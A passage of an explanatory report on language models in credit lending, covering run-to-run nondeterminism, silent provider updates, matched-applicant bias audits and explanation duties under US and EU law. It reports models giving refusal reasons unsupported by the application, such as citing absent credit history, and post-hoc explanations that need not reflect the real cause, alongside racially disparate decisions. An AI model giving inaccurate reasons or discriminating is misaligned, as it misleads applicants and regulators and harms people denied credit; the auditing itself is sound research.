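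The requests were close calls for DeepSeek and the past cases were unusually similar to them, so the effects would probably be smaller for a typical application. Credit prompts also differ in what their labels mean. In the prompts that Lavecchia and colleagues gave GPT-4o, the labels recorded how past loans had turned out, which is useful evidence about a similar applicant. If the labels instead record which applicants a lender's staff approved, a model that follows them may repeat their wrongful refusals.

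### Why identical prompts can get different answers

Sampling is the simplest cause of variation between identical runs. If a model gives "bad" a probability of 55% and "good" 45%, two runs at a temperature of 1 will disagree 49.5% of the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45). At 95% and 5%, they will disagree 9.5% of the time. Identical runs therefore disagree mostly about borderline applicants.

Lenders cannot always try to prevent this by setting the temperature to 0, because several recent models do not allow it. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rejected the setting in the tests for *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026). *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 rejects any temperature setting, and *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports the same of OpenAI's GPT-5 series of reasoning models.

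Even at a temperature of 0, a shared server can give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the computer rounds the first sum, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

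A server processes prompts from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. Traffic from other users can therefore slightly change the model's scores for "good" and "bad". A fixed random seed does not prevent this because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the seed controls the random draw but not the arithmetic before it.

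Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 replies were the same. In a separate speed test, this change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode in SGLang, a free program that lenders can use to run their own language models.

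A one-word answer is much less exposed to rounding than a long reply, because there are fewer tokens at which runs can diverge. If rounding changes the gap between the two labels' scores by a small amount Δ, the probability p of a label changes by roughly

p(1 − p) × Δ

With a Δ of 0.1, a probability of 50% moves by about 2.5 points and one of 98% by only 0.2. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in small downloadable models from four families, running each model 50 times per prompt. Probabilities between 10% and 90% varied significantly, while those near 0% or 100% varied very little. Larger batches increased the variation. At a temperature of 0, rounding can change a one-word label only if the two labels' scores are almost tied.

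This protection is weaker when a model reasons before it gives its one-word answer. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, tiny rounding differences early in a model's reasoning can grow into different chains of thought and affect its accuracy. A lender that lets a model reason to improve its labels may therefore make them less repeatable.

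### How often labels change

In measurements on recent models, the variation between repeated runs ranges from none to a good deal. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) had GPT-5.4 decide twice, under the same conditions, which of 1,131 research records to keep for a review. The two runs kept 493 and 509 records and found 261 and 262 of the 316 that belonged in the review. They disagreed on 94 records, or 8.3%, even though these totals were almost identical. A lender that tracked only its approval rate and overall accuracy would miss similar changes in which applicants were approved.

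In contrast, *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite each gave the same label every time the researchers repeated a request to classify a Reddit comment. The screening task used files containing many records, while the Reddit task used one short comment at a time, which may explain part of the difference.

In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) tested five models on financial tasks at a temperature of 0. In 16 runs, two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-3-8B, always produced identical text. OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B did so in only 12.5% of runs. The researchers conclude that small models are better suited to regulated work, including credit, where a bank may have to show that identical customers get identical decisions. Both researchers work at IBM, which makes Granite.

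The experiment's tasks were answering questions about company filings, summarizing information for clients and writing database queries, so it does not establish that conclusion for credit. Two replies counted as different if a single character differed, so a model could be rated inconsistent even if it made the same decision every time. The small models' perfect consistency also does not mean their answers were correct, since the models in the 2023 credit benchmark that gave every applicant the same label were perfectly consistent too.

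There is little direct evidence on loans. The stable predictions for Chilean loans came from older models. Datta and Prahallad ran a newer test of Claude Sonnet 5 on credit card clients and saved Claude's replies. Anyone can reproduce their exact figures from those replies, but this does not show that Claude would answer the same way again. They also gave Claude the clients' details in groups of 20, so one client's details could have influenced another's label.

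### When the provider changes the model

A lender that rents a model over the internet can also get different decisions because the provider has changed the service. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) explains that providers update the model's weights, safety rules and servers without changing the address customers send requests to. After an update, the model may become less accurate, refuse requests it used to answer, or reply in a format the lender's software can't read. The changes that *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists include compressing a model to make it cheaper to run and editing the hidden instructions that accompany each prompt.

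*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive, even for models with downloadable weights. The study checked 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months, requesting a single token each time and looking for shifts in its probabilities. It estimated that hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at the price of GPT-4.1. The method works only if the provider reveals token probabilities, and a shift in probabilities does not necessarily change any label.

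Some providers offer fixed, dated versions of a model, so the lender at least knows which version it requested. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that without reliable information about changes, the model described in a company's compliance documents may not be the one customers encounter. A lender's evidence that a model was accurate or fair may then apply to a version it no longer uses.

To find out whether an update matters, a lender can keep a fixed set of past applications and run it through both versions. *RADE* (2026) defines the drift between them as the share of requests that get a different outcome:

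D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here g_old(x) and g_new(x) are the two versions' decisions on application x. Suppose each version approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, but the new one refuses 50 people the old one approved and approves 50 the old one refused. The approval rate stays at 70%, but the drift is 10% because 100 of the 1,000 decisions changed. The lender could tell whether the new decisions are better only from those 100 people's repayment records, and it will have none for applicants it turned away.

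The lender also needs to know how often the old version gives different answers to the same application. If two runs of the old version differ on 8% of applications, as GPT-5.4's did on research records, a drift of 10% may be mostly ordinary variation between runs. If the old version always gives the same answer, all of the drift comes from the update.

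## Same finances, different group: matched-applicant audits

Repeated prompts can also test for discrimination. Researchers create a matched pair of applications that differ in only one fact about the applicant, such as race, and ask the model the same question about each. If the model reliably approves one and refuses the other, that fact caused the difference.

Matched-applicant audits have found gaps in both directions. In tests of models mostly from 2023 and 2024, Black applicants and minority neighbourhoods usually got worse answers. An October 2026 study of 18 models found slightly higher credit ratings for Black applicants than for White ones, and the lowest ratings for White men without degrees.

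### What a matched pair can show

Comparing real applicants from different groups cannot show whether a lender discriminates, because the applicants' finances also differ. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, analysed nearly all US mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. Racial and ethnic gaps in approval shrank but remained after they allowed for credit score, debt and down payment. They do not treat this as a test of discrimination, since lenders also consider facts missing from the data. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* estimates the remaining gap in refusals at 1 to 2 percentage points and concludes that unrecorded risks explain at least some of it.

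In a matched pair nothing is missing, because the researchers write both versions. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, describe the model as a function G that turns an application into an answer. If x stands for the applicant's finances, and a and b are two values of the trait, then

effect of the trait = G(b, x) − G(a, x)

A language model can assess each version of an application without having seen the other, whereas a loan officer who had seen one might recognise the second. Cook and Kazinnik ran their models on their own hardware at a temperature of 0, so that the same prompt always gave the same answer. On a shared server, identical prompts can get different answers, so researchers have to compare many pairs or run each version several times.

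For yes-or-no decisions, the gap in refusal rates depends only on pairs whose two versions get different decisions. If a model refuses only version B in r of n pairs and only version A in s, the gap is (r − s) / n. If r is 60, s is 50 and n is 1,000, the gap is only 1 percentage point, even though changing the trait changed the decision in 110 pairs.

Some audits state the trait outright ("Race: Black"), while others use a proxy, such as a name or a neighbourhood. Stating the trait makes it easier to attribute a gap between groups to that trait. A proxy is closer to what a lender's prompt would contain, but it also carries other information, which may contribute to the gap.

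A model can treat identical files alike and still have different error rates for different groups. Suppose a model approves everyone with a savings account and refuses everyone else. Among reliable borrowers, 80 of 100 in one group have an account, and 50 of 100 in another do. Changing the stated group never changes an answer, so a matched-pair audit would show no gap, yet the model wrongly refuses 20% of the first group's reliable borrowers and 50% of the second's. If it also approved 30 reliable borrowers from the second group who have no account, the error rates would be equal, but the model would be treating identical files differently. The bias tests by Feng and colleagues compared error rates, while the audits below compare answers to files that differ only in the stated group.

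### When the prompt states the applicant's race

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) wrote six versions of each of 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022, one for each combination of race (Black or White) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). They asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and what interest rate to offer.

GPT-4 Turbo approved the Black versions of the applications 8.5 percentage points less often than the White versions. It also recommended interest rates for them that were 35 basis points higher (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). A drop of about 120 points in a White applicant's credit score would reduce the chance of approval by the same amount. Both gaps were wider for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, they were 13.3 percentage points for approval and 47 basis points for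 interest.

In another run, the researchers also sent versions that left race out. Compared with these, describing the applicant as Black lowered approvals by 7.7 points, describing the applicant as Hispanic lowered them by 1.2, and describing the applicant as White raised them by 0.8. Most of the gap between Black and White applicants therefore came from fewer approvals for Black applicants. In separate tests, GPT-4 Turbo approved 70-year-olds 1.6 points less often than 30-year-olds and showed no significant difference between men and women.

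Bowen and colleagues tested seven other models on the same applications. The table shows the result for Black versions minus the result for White versions.

| Model | Approval (percentage points) | Interest rate (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | −31.9 | +47.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | −8.3 | +36.5 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | +0.3 (not significant) | +9.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −8.5 | +35.2 |
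| Claude 3 Sonnet | −1.1 | +19.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | −9.8 | +23.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | none (approved everyone) | +6.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.3 (not significant) | +23.7 |

All eight models recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, including the three with no significant gap in approvals. An audit of only the one-word answers would have missed the disparity in those three. The two Llama models approved almost everyone, so their approval rates could differ only slightly between groups.

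Claude 3 Opus answered 99.6% of the White versions of the applications but only 74.3% of the Black versions, and its 9.8-point gap covers only the prompts it answered. When it had room to explain, it often objected to the application including race. Software that allowed only "good" or "bad" would have recorded these objections as one of those two labels.

Cook and Kazinnik tested five downloadable models in July 2024 on 197 simulated mortgage applicants. One prompt gave only the applicant's credit score and race. Another also gave income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's price). The table shows how much more interest, in basis points, the models assigned to Black applicants.

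| Model | Credit score only | Fuller application |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 32 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20 | 14 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 16 |

For comparison, Cook and Kazinnik cite a study of real mortgages from 2020 that found Black borrowers paying 13.1 basis points more, or 6.5 after adjusting for their finances. Four of the five models had a gap larger than 6.5 basis points when given the fuller application.

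More financial detail reduced the gap for two models and widened it for two others. Command R favoured Black applicants by nearly one percentage point when given only the credit score, but favoured White applicants when given more information.

Changing the one word that gave the loan officer's race could also reverse the result. When the short prompt told Mistral that it was a White loan officer, its rates were 31 basis points higher for Black applicants. They were 37 points lower when it was told it was a Black officer, and almost the same when it was told it was a Latino officer. With the fuller application, rates were slightly higher for Black applicants whichever of the three races the officer was given, by 7 to 14 points. The paper's appendix reports the same test for Command R. When the officer is Black or White, Command R's gaps are in the opposite direction to those in the table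 above, under both prompts. Either Command R is extremely sensitive to the officer's race or one set of figures has the wrong sign.

### Names, cities and universities

A lender is unlikely to state an applicant's race in a prompt, but it may well include a name or an address. Bowen and colleagues repeated their test with names that more than 80% of people in an earlier survey had perceived as Black or as White. GPT-4 Turbo approved applicants with Black names 1.3 percentage points less often, and its interest rates for them were 10 basis points higher. The researchers also compared the cities with the largest and smallest Black populations in each state. Interest rates were 6 basis points higher in the cities with the largest Black populations, but approvals did not differ significantly.

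These gaps are much smaller than those for stated race, partly because the signals are weaker. In 12 states, the Black share of the population differed by less than 5 percentage points between the two cities. A name or city may also suggest something about income or the local economy, as Bowen and colleagues acknowledge.

Cook and Kazinnik varied the applicant's university between Howard, a historically Black university, and Brigham Young, where fewer than 1% of students are Black. With the fuller application, the models set interest rates 1 to 16 basis points higher for Howard graduates. This comparison does not isolate race, because 99% of Brigham Young's students are Latter-day Saints and the universities also differ in location and reputation. But the researchers found that each university's name strongly activated the parts of the models that responded to stated race, so race probably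 accounts for some of the gap.

### Neighbourhoods in real applications

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, changed the neighbourhood instead of the applicant. They started with home loan applications that US lenders had refused in 2023, all for homes in census tracts (small areas with published population statistics) with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. For each one, they wrote a second version set in a mostly White tract with a similar average income in the same metropolitan area.

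This gave 8,373 pairs from California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas. The two versions in each pair had the same income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio. They differed in two lines, which gave the tract's income relative to the metropolitan area and its "minority population" as a percentage. Four downloadable models with 7 to 8 billion parameters judged both versions under four different prompts, for 267,936 evaluations. One of the models, Llama-Open-Finance-8B, is a version of Llama 3.1 further trained on financial text.

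The researchers analysed each of the 15 combinations of state and group separately. The table shows the results for the standard prompt, which contained no instruction about bias.

| Model | Average gap in refusals (points) | Significant gaps, out of 15 | Refused, Hispanic tracts in New York | Refused, matched White tracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 15 | 54.7% | 34.0% |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 13 | 50.4% | 37.3% |
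| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 11 | 59.0% | 54.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | 2 | 20.9% | 20.9% |

The largest gap, 20.6 points, was for Hispanic tracts in New York under Llama-3.1-8B. The model refused about 204 of the 373 applications in their real neighbourhoods and 127 of the same applications in White neighbourhoods. Mistral-7B had almost no gap anywhere. Its two significant differences, for Black tracts in Georgia and Illinois, were 1.3 and 2.3 points.

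The averages give every combination the same weight, although California has 1,690 Hispanic pairs and 44 Black ones. Weighting every pair equally lowers the average for Llama-3.1-8B from 12.0 points to about 10.4.

The prompt gave one overall minority percentage and never mentioned Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. Differences between the three groups' results must therefore come from the minority percentages, tract incomes and finances in those applications, rather than from a model's bias for or against a particular group. Agarwal and colleagues call the percentage a proxy because it describes the area, not the applicant. But the models were given the area's racial make-up directly, so the experiment does not show whether they would infer it from an address.

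The other changed line, tract income, also leaves some doubt. The researchers chose the White tract with the closest income and accepted differences of up to 10%. If the White tracts were slightly richer on average, income would explain part of the gap. With such close matching, income seems unlikely to explain gaps of 10 or 20 points, but a version that changed only the minority percentage would have removed the doubt.

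The gaps are probably larger than they would be for ordinary applicants, because a lender had refused every application in the sample. Many were therefore weak or borderline cases, in which a small influence is more likely to change the decision. Bowen and colleagues also found the widest gaps among risky loans. The applications contained no credit score, which real lenders rely on heavily, so the models may have put more weight on the neighbourhood. The researchers never moved an application from a White tract to a minority one, so the results cover only the kinds of finances found among refused applicants in minority tracts.

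### Different reasons for the same refusal

Lenders report why they refuse a mortgage by choosing from nine standard codes, such as debt-to-income ratio, credit history, collateral or "other". Agarwal and colleagues asked the models to do the same, then compared the codes a model chose when it refused both versions of an application.

Mistral-7B's refusal rates for the two neighbourhoods were nearly equal, but the reason codes it gave differed. It gave more codes for the minority version in 12 of the 15 combinations. For Hispanic tracts in New York, it gave an average of 3.47 codes, compared with 2.56 for the same applicants in White tracts. It chose "other", which doesn't tell applicants what to fix or dispute, for 51.3% of the minority versions and 7.7% of the White ones, or about 40 and 6 of the 78 pairs.

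Some codes had no basis in the application. Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral more often for minority tracts in 13 combinations, although the loan-to-value ratio was the same in both versions. Llama-Open-Finance-8B cited credit history in 52.6% of refusals for Black tracts in Georgia and 45.9% for the matched White tracts, but the prompt contained no information about credit history.

The researchers also compared the models' codes with those of the real lenders, using the Jaccard similarity:

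J = number of codes both gave / number of codes either gave

If a lender cites debt and collateral, and a model cites debt, credit history and "other", they share one code out of four, so J is 0.25. Average J ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. This is low, but the lenders had seen credit reports and documents that the models had not. For three of the models, J was on average 0.01 to 0.02 lower for the minority version, even though that version was the real application. Most of the extra codes were therefore not ones the lender had used for that applicant.

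### Telling the model not to discriminate

When Bowen and colleagues added a sentence telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" in each decision, the gap in approvals between Black and White applicants disappeared, and the gap in interest rates fell from 35 to 14 basis points. Approvals of Black applicants rose by almost 9 percentage points, while those of White applicants hardly changed.

Another wording told the model to comply with fair lending law. It narrowed the approval gap to 2.4 points and the interest gap to 25 basis points, but partly by worsening outcomes for White applicants, whose approvals fell by 4.2 points and whose interest rates rose by 18 basis points. Black applicants' approvals rose by 1.9 points, but their interest rates also rose, by about 7 basis points. A lender that tracked only the interest gap would have counted this as an improvement, even though rates rose for both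 groups.

Agarwal and colleagues tested three instructions on their smaller models. The first was to make fair decisions that comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US law against discrimination in lending. The second was not to let the neighbourhood's population influence the decision. In the third, they told the model that it was a fair-lending examiner and that decisions influenced by neighbourhood demographics would be illegal. The table gives the average gap in refusals, in percentage points.

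| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Be fair and obey the law | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Ignore the neighbourhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Act as an examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

Telling Llama-3.1-8B exactly what to ignore halved its gap, but no instruction reduced the gap in all four models, and the examiner role widened it in three. Deleting the line about minority population would be simpler than telling a model to ignore it, but names, addresses and other proxies could remain.

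The instructions also changed the reasons the models gave. With no instruction, the models chose "other" significantly more often for the minority version in 20 of 60 combinations of model, state and group. This rose to 35 when the prompt asked for fairness and to 29 with the examiner role. It fell to 15 when the prompt said to ignore the neighbourhood, although Agarwal and colleagues describe the increase as a general effect of anti-bias prompts. Under that same instruction, Llama-3.1-8B cited credit history more often for minority tracts in 10 of its 15 combinations, up from none.

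The two studies' results may conflict because GPT-4 Turbo is a much larger model, or because a stated race is easier to ignore than a percentage among other figures. Prompt formatting may also have contributed. Agarwal and colleagues used one chat format for all four models instead of the format each had learned in training, which can weaken the effect of the anti-bias instructions.

Cook and Kazinnik suspect that such instructions hide bias without removing it, but they did not test one. Instead, they adjusted the models' internal calculations. They gave each model pairs of sentences that differed only in the words "Black" and "white", found the typical difference in its internal numbers, and then added or subtracted a multiple of that difference while the model judged applications. This narrowed the interest gap by about a third on average, and by up to 72%. However, they chose the adjustment's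 strength using the same 197 applicants on whom they measured its success. They also applied it to only one group's applications, so a lender would have to know each applicant's race to use it.

### Higher ratings for Black applicants

*White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested 18 models from 12 developers on applications for credit, jobs and rented homes. Each model rated 32 versions of each application ten times, giving 17,280 ratings in total. The versions covered every combination of gender (man or woman), race (Black or White), age (young or old), citizenship (Western or non-Western) and education (with or without a degree).

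The credit prompt asked for a score from 0 ("definitely reject") to 100 ("definitely approve") for a three-year, $10,000 loan with no collateral. The applicant's finances were the same in every version: a full-time job held for three years, an income of $50,000, monthly debt payments of $500, a credit score of 680, savings of $5,000, and no late payments in five years.

Average credit ratings ranged from 75.9 for White men without degrees to 78.8 for Black women with degrees. The table shows the average effect of each trait, with the other traits balanced.

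| Comparison | Difference in credit rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Degree rather than none | +1.54 | 0.66 to 2.42 |
| Black rather than White | +0.94 | 0.31 to 1.58 |
| Woman rather than man | +0.53 | 0.26 to 0.81 |
| Old rather than young | −0.41 | −0.71 to −0.10 |
| Non-Western rather than Western citizen | −0.61 | −1.27 to 0.06 |

Having a degree accounts for about half of the 2.9-point gap between the lowest and highest groups. A lender could argue that education is some indication of future income, but could not argue the same of race. The race effect alone is just under one point on a 100-point scale. It favoured Black applicants in 14 of the 18 models, but Claude Sonnet 5 was among those that rated them lower. White men without degrees had the lowest credit rating in 9 models, including one possible tie, and the lowest or second-lowest in 16.

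The lender's cut-off determines whether such differences would change any decisions. If the lender approved ratings of 70 or more, the average applicant from every group would pass. At 77, the average White man without a degree would fail and the average Black woman with a degree would pass. The study used only one financial profile, a fairly sound one, so it cannot show whether the gaps grow or reverse for riskier applicants.

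### Why the results point in different directions

Two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3, appear in both Cook and Kazinnik's study and the neighbourhood audit. In Cook and Kazinnik's study, which stated the applicant's race and used a fuller application, Llama had a smaller gap than Mistral, 5 basis points against 14. In the neighbourhood audit, which used neighbourhood percentages, Llama's gap in refusals was 12 percentage points and Mistral's was close to zero. Audits can therefore rank the same two models in opposite orders, depending on how they signal the group and what decision they ask for.

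The same model can favour different groups of applicants depending on the question. When Mistral was given only race and a low credit score, it assigned Black applicants higher interest rates but also had higher confidence in approving their loans. Chupilkin's 0-to-100 ratings may not match either result.

The size of a gap can also change over time. When Bowen and colleagues repeated their main test on GPT-4 Turbo three months later, still at temperature 0, the approval gap had grown from 8.5 to 13.5 points and the interest rate gap from 35 to 44 basis points. They could not tell whether OpenAI had changed the model or the answers had varied by chance. Outside lending, *Beyond the Binary* (Huang, Shamim and colleagues, 2026) audited six models on insurance claims and concluded that tests with a single prompt and only two genders give a misleading picture of bias.

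The models in the October 2026 study may favour Black applicants because developers have changed how they train them. Chupilkin suggests training on human feedback as a possible cause, but did not test this. The prompt may also matter. It listed race, sex, age and citizenship in one sentence, which could trigger associations with discrimination more strongly than a line in a mortgage form. Bowen and colleagues' prompts had a plain "Race" field and included many weaker applications. Running those prompts on the 2026 models would show how much of the reversal comes from the models and how much from the study design.

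Repayment records could show whether a gap reflects real differences in risk. Bowen and colleagues looked at 1,000 approved mortgages with known outcomes. GPT-4 Turbo recommended similar interest rates for Black and White borrowers with similar finances when the prompt left out race, but recommended rates 43 basis points higher for Black borrowers when race was included. Black borrowers had not fallen behind on payments significantly more often than White borrowers, so the researchers conclude that risk did not justify the extra interest. The sample was too small to be sure, because after adjusting for finances, the 95% interval for the difference in late-payment rates runs from about 11 percentage points lower for Black borrowers to 6 percentage points higher.

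## Whether the model can give true reasons for a refusal

In the United States and the European Union, a lender often must tell a refused applicant what actually decided the case. A language model that has answered "bad" will readily write a reason if asked, but the reason may be false. In the neighbourhood audit, one model justified refusals by citing credit histories that were not in the applications. The few credit studies that have checked whether models' reasons are true found that language models can copy a correct list of reasons almost perfectly but are poor at working one out.

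### What a refused applicant in the United States is owed

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, sets the rules for notifying applicants of credit decisions. *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. A lender that refuses a consumer must normally send a written adverse action notice that either gives specific reasons or tells the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. If the applicant asks, the lender has 30 days to reply.

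The reasons a lender gives for a refusal must include the principal ones. The lender can't just refer to its internal standards or write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Writing that the model answered "bad" would not be enough either, because it also tells applicants only that they did not pass.

The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons given for a refusal "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose a principal reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as with the age of the applicant's car. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can just give "length of residence" as a reason. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

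For scoring systems, the interpretation allows lenders to choose the reasons in several ways. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for savings and 15 for time in their job, and those who just passed average 30 and 20. The applicant is 20 points short on savings and 5 short on time in their job, so savings is the main reason for the refusal. This method needs a separate score for each factor, which a one-word answer does not provide.

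A lender also can't substitute a credit bureau's reasons for its own. If it used a credit score in the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) separately requires it to disclose the key factors that lowered the score. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains that FCRA notices are meant to alert consumers to negative information. The CFPB states that they do not replace the reasons for the refusal.

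The bureau once explicitly applied these rules to algorithms. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders still owe specific reasons when an algorithm is too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. The law firm Krieg DeVault quotes its central point, that a lender cannot excuse itself because its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". Circular 2023-03 covered the sample forms that lenders use for their notices.

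CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. The bureau withdrew 67 documents that day. Its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), cites a general policy against issuing guidance and does not dispute any of the documents' conclusions. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises consumers' lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

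A lender that uses a language model still has to give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal, because this duty comes from Regulation B and not from the circulars. The bureau amended the regulation in 2026, but none of the three changes listed in the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concerns adverse action notices. However, lenders no longer have federal guidance that addresses complex algorithms by name.

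### The right to an explanation in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what this means for credit in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

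A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found she was not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing. An Austrian court saw clear signs that this information did not match the assessment behind the refusal.

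The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the applicant could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let her understand which of her data the company used and how. A company must explain even a complex system. A formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant can see.

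The ruling also suggests a kind of explanation that lenders could give when they use a language model. A court may accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. To produce one, a lender could rerun the refused application with higher incomes and record the income at which "bad" becomes "good". This would test the model's behaviour instead of relying on reasons the model generates. The lender would have to repeat the test, because labels can also change between identical runs.

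The duty to explain can apply to companies that do not make the final decision. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 ruling about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. A supplier that sells a language model's credit labels to banks could therefore have to give applicants an explanation too.

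### A reason requested afterwards is new text

If a lender asks why after a one-word answer, the model writes its reason from

p(reason | prompt, label, request for a reason)

The label is now part of the input, so the model is likely to produce reasons that fit it. If the software replaced "bad" with "good" before asking for reasons, the model would probably explain the approval just as fluently. The German applicant's prompt lists an overdrawn account, which could support a refusal, and at least seven years in the same job, which could support an approval.

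If the model is asked for its reasons in the same conversation, it can still use the internal numbers it calculated while reading the application. But these do not include a list of how much each fact moved the scores for "good" and "bad", and the explanation does not have to agree with them. If the model is asked later, it has to process the application again. Under Regulation B, an applicant may request reasons weeks after the refusal, and the provider could have replaced the model by then.

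Label bias, a model's tendency to favour one answer word over another, can tip a borderline application from "good" to "bad". When this happens, the decisive cause of the refusal is not in the application, so no list of facts about the applicant can include it.

Even reasons the model writes before the label can leave out something that influenced the result. AlMarri et al. cite 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues, who found that such step-by-step explanations can be misleading.

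Even a careful reader cannot tell from an explanation whether the facts it cites influenced the prediction. The expert who rated explanations of Chilean loan predictions could judge whether they made sense for the borrower, but not whether they gave the true reasons for the prediction.

### Measuring what moved the prediction

A lender can get better evidence by changing the application and measuring how the prediction changes. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is a common way to do this. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. In this case, the players are the features.

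Suppose a model uses only income and missed payments, and an applicant has a low income and several missed payments. The predictions are invented.

| What the model knows about the applicant | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 20% |
| Low income only | 30% |
| Missed payments only | 40% |
| Both | 60% |

If income comes first, it adds 10 points and missed payments then add 30. If missed payments come first, they add 20 points and income then adds 20. SHAP averages over the two orders:

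income: (10 + 20) / 2 = 15 points

missed payments: (30 + 20) / 2 = 25 points

Together they account for the whole 40-point difference between this applicant and the starting value of 20%. In general,

prediction = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

where φ₀ is the starting value and each other φ is one feature's contribution. To hide a feature from the model, the software usually replaces it with values from other applicants and averages the resulting predictions. With 21 features there are about 5 × 10¹⁹ possible orders, so researchers sample a few.

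SHAP works best on a probability, because a one-word answer stays the same through most small changes to the input. SHAP values also describe the model, not the borrower, so a contribution of 25 points from missed payments does not mean that those payments would cause a default.

SHAP also does not reveal label bias. When SHAP is applied to the gap between the scores for "bad" and "good", a bias that adds the same amount to that gap for every applicant goes entirely into φ₀. The contributions of income and missed payments stay the same, even if the bias turned an approval into a refusal.

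### Three open models and their own explanations

AlMarri et al. used SHAP to compare three small open language models with LightGBM on Lending Club loans issued between 2007 and 2016. LightGBM was trained on 80% of about 396,000 loans, while the language models were given no past cases. From 21 features of a loan, each language model generated a probability of repayment and a short explanation, rather than a one-word answer.

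LightGBM had an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.67 for Gemma 2 9B, 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.61 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Combining LightGBM with Gemma gave 0.70, worse than LightGBM alone.

The researchers calculated SHAP values for 250 loans. The table lists seven of the ten features they reported and how many percentage points each moved the predicted probability on average.

| Feature | LightGBM | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
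|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-grade | 6.2 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Annual income | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
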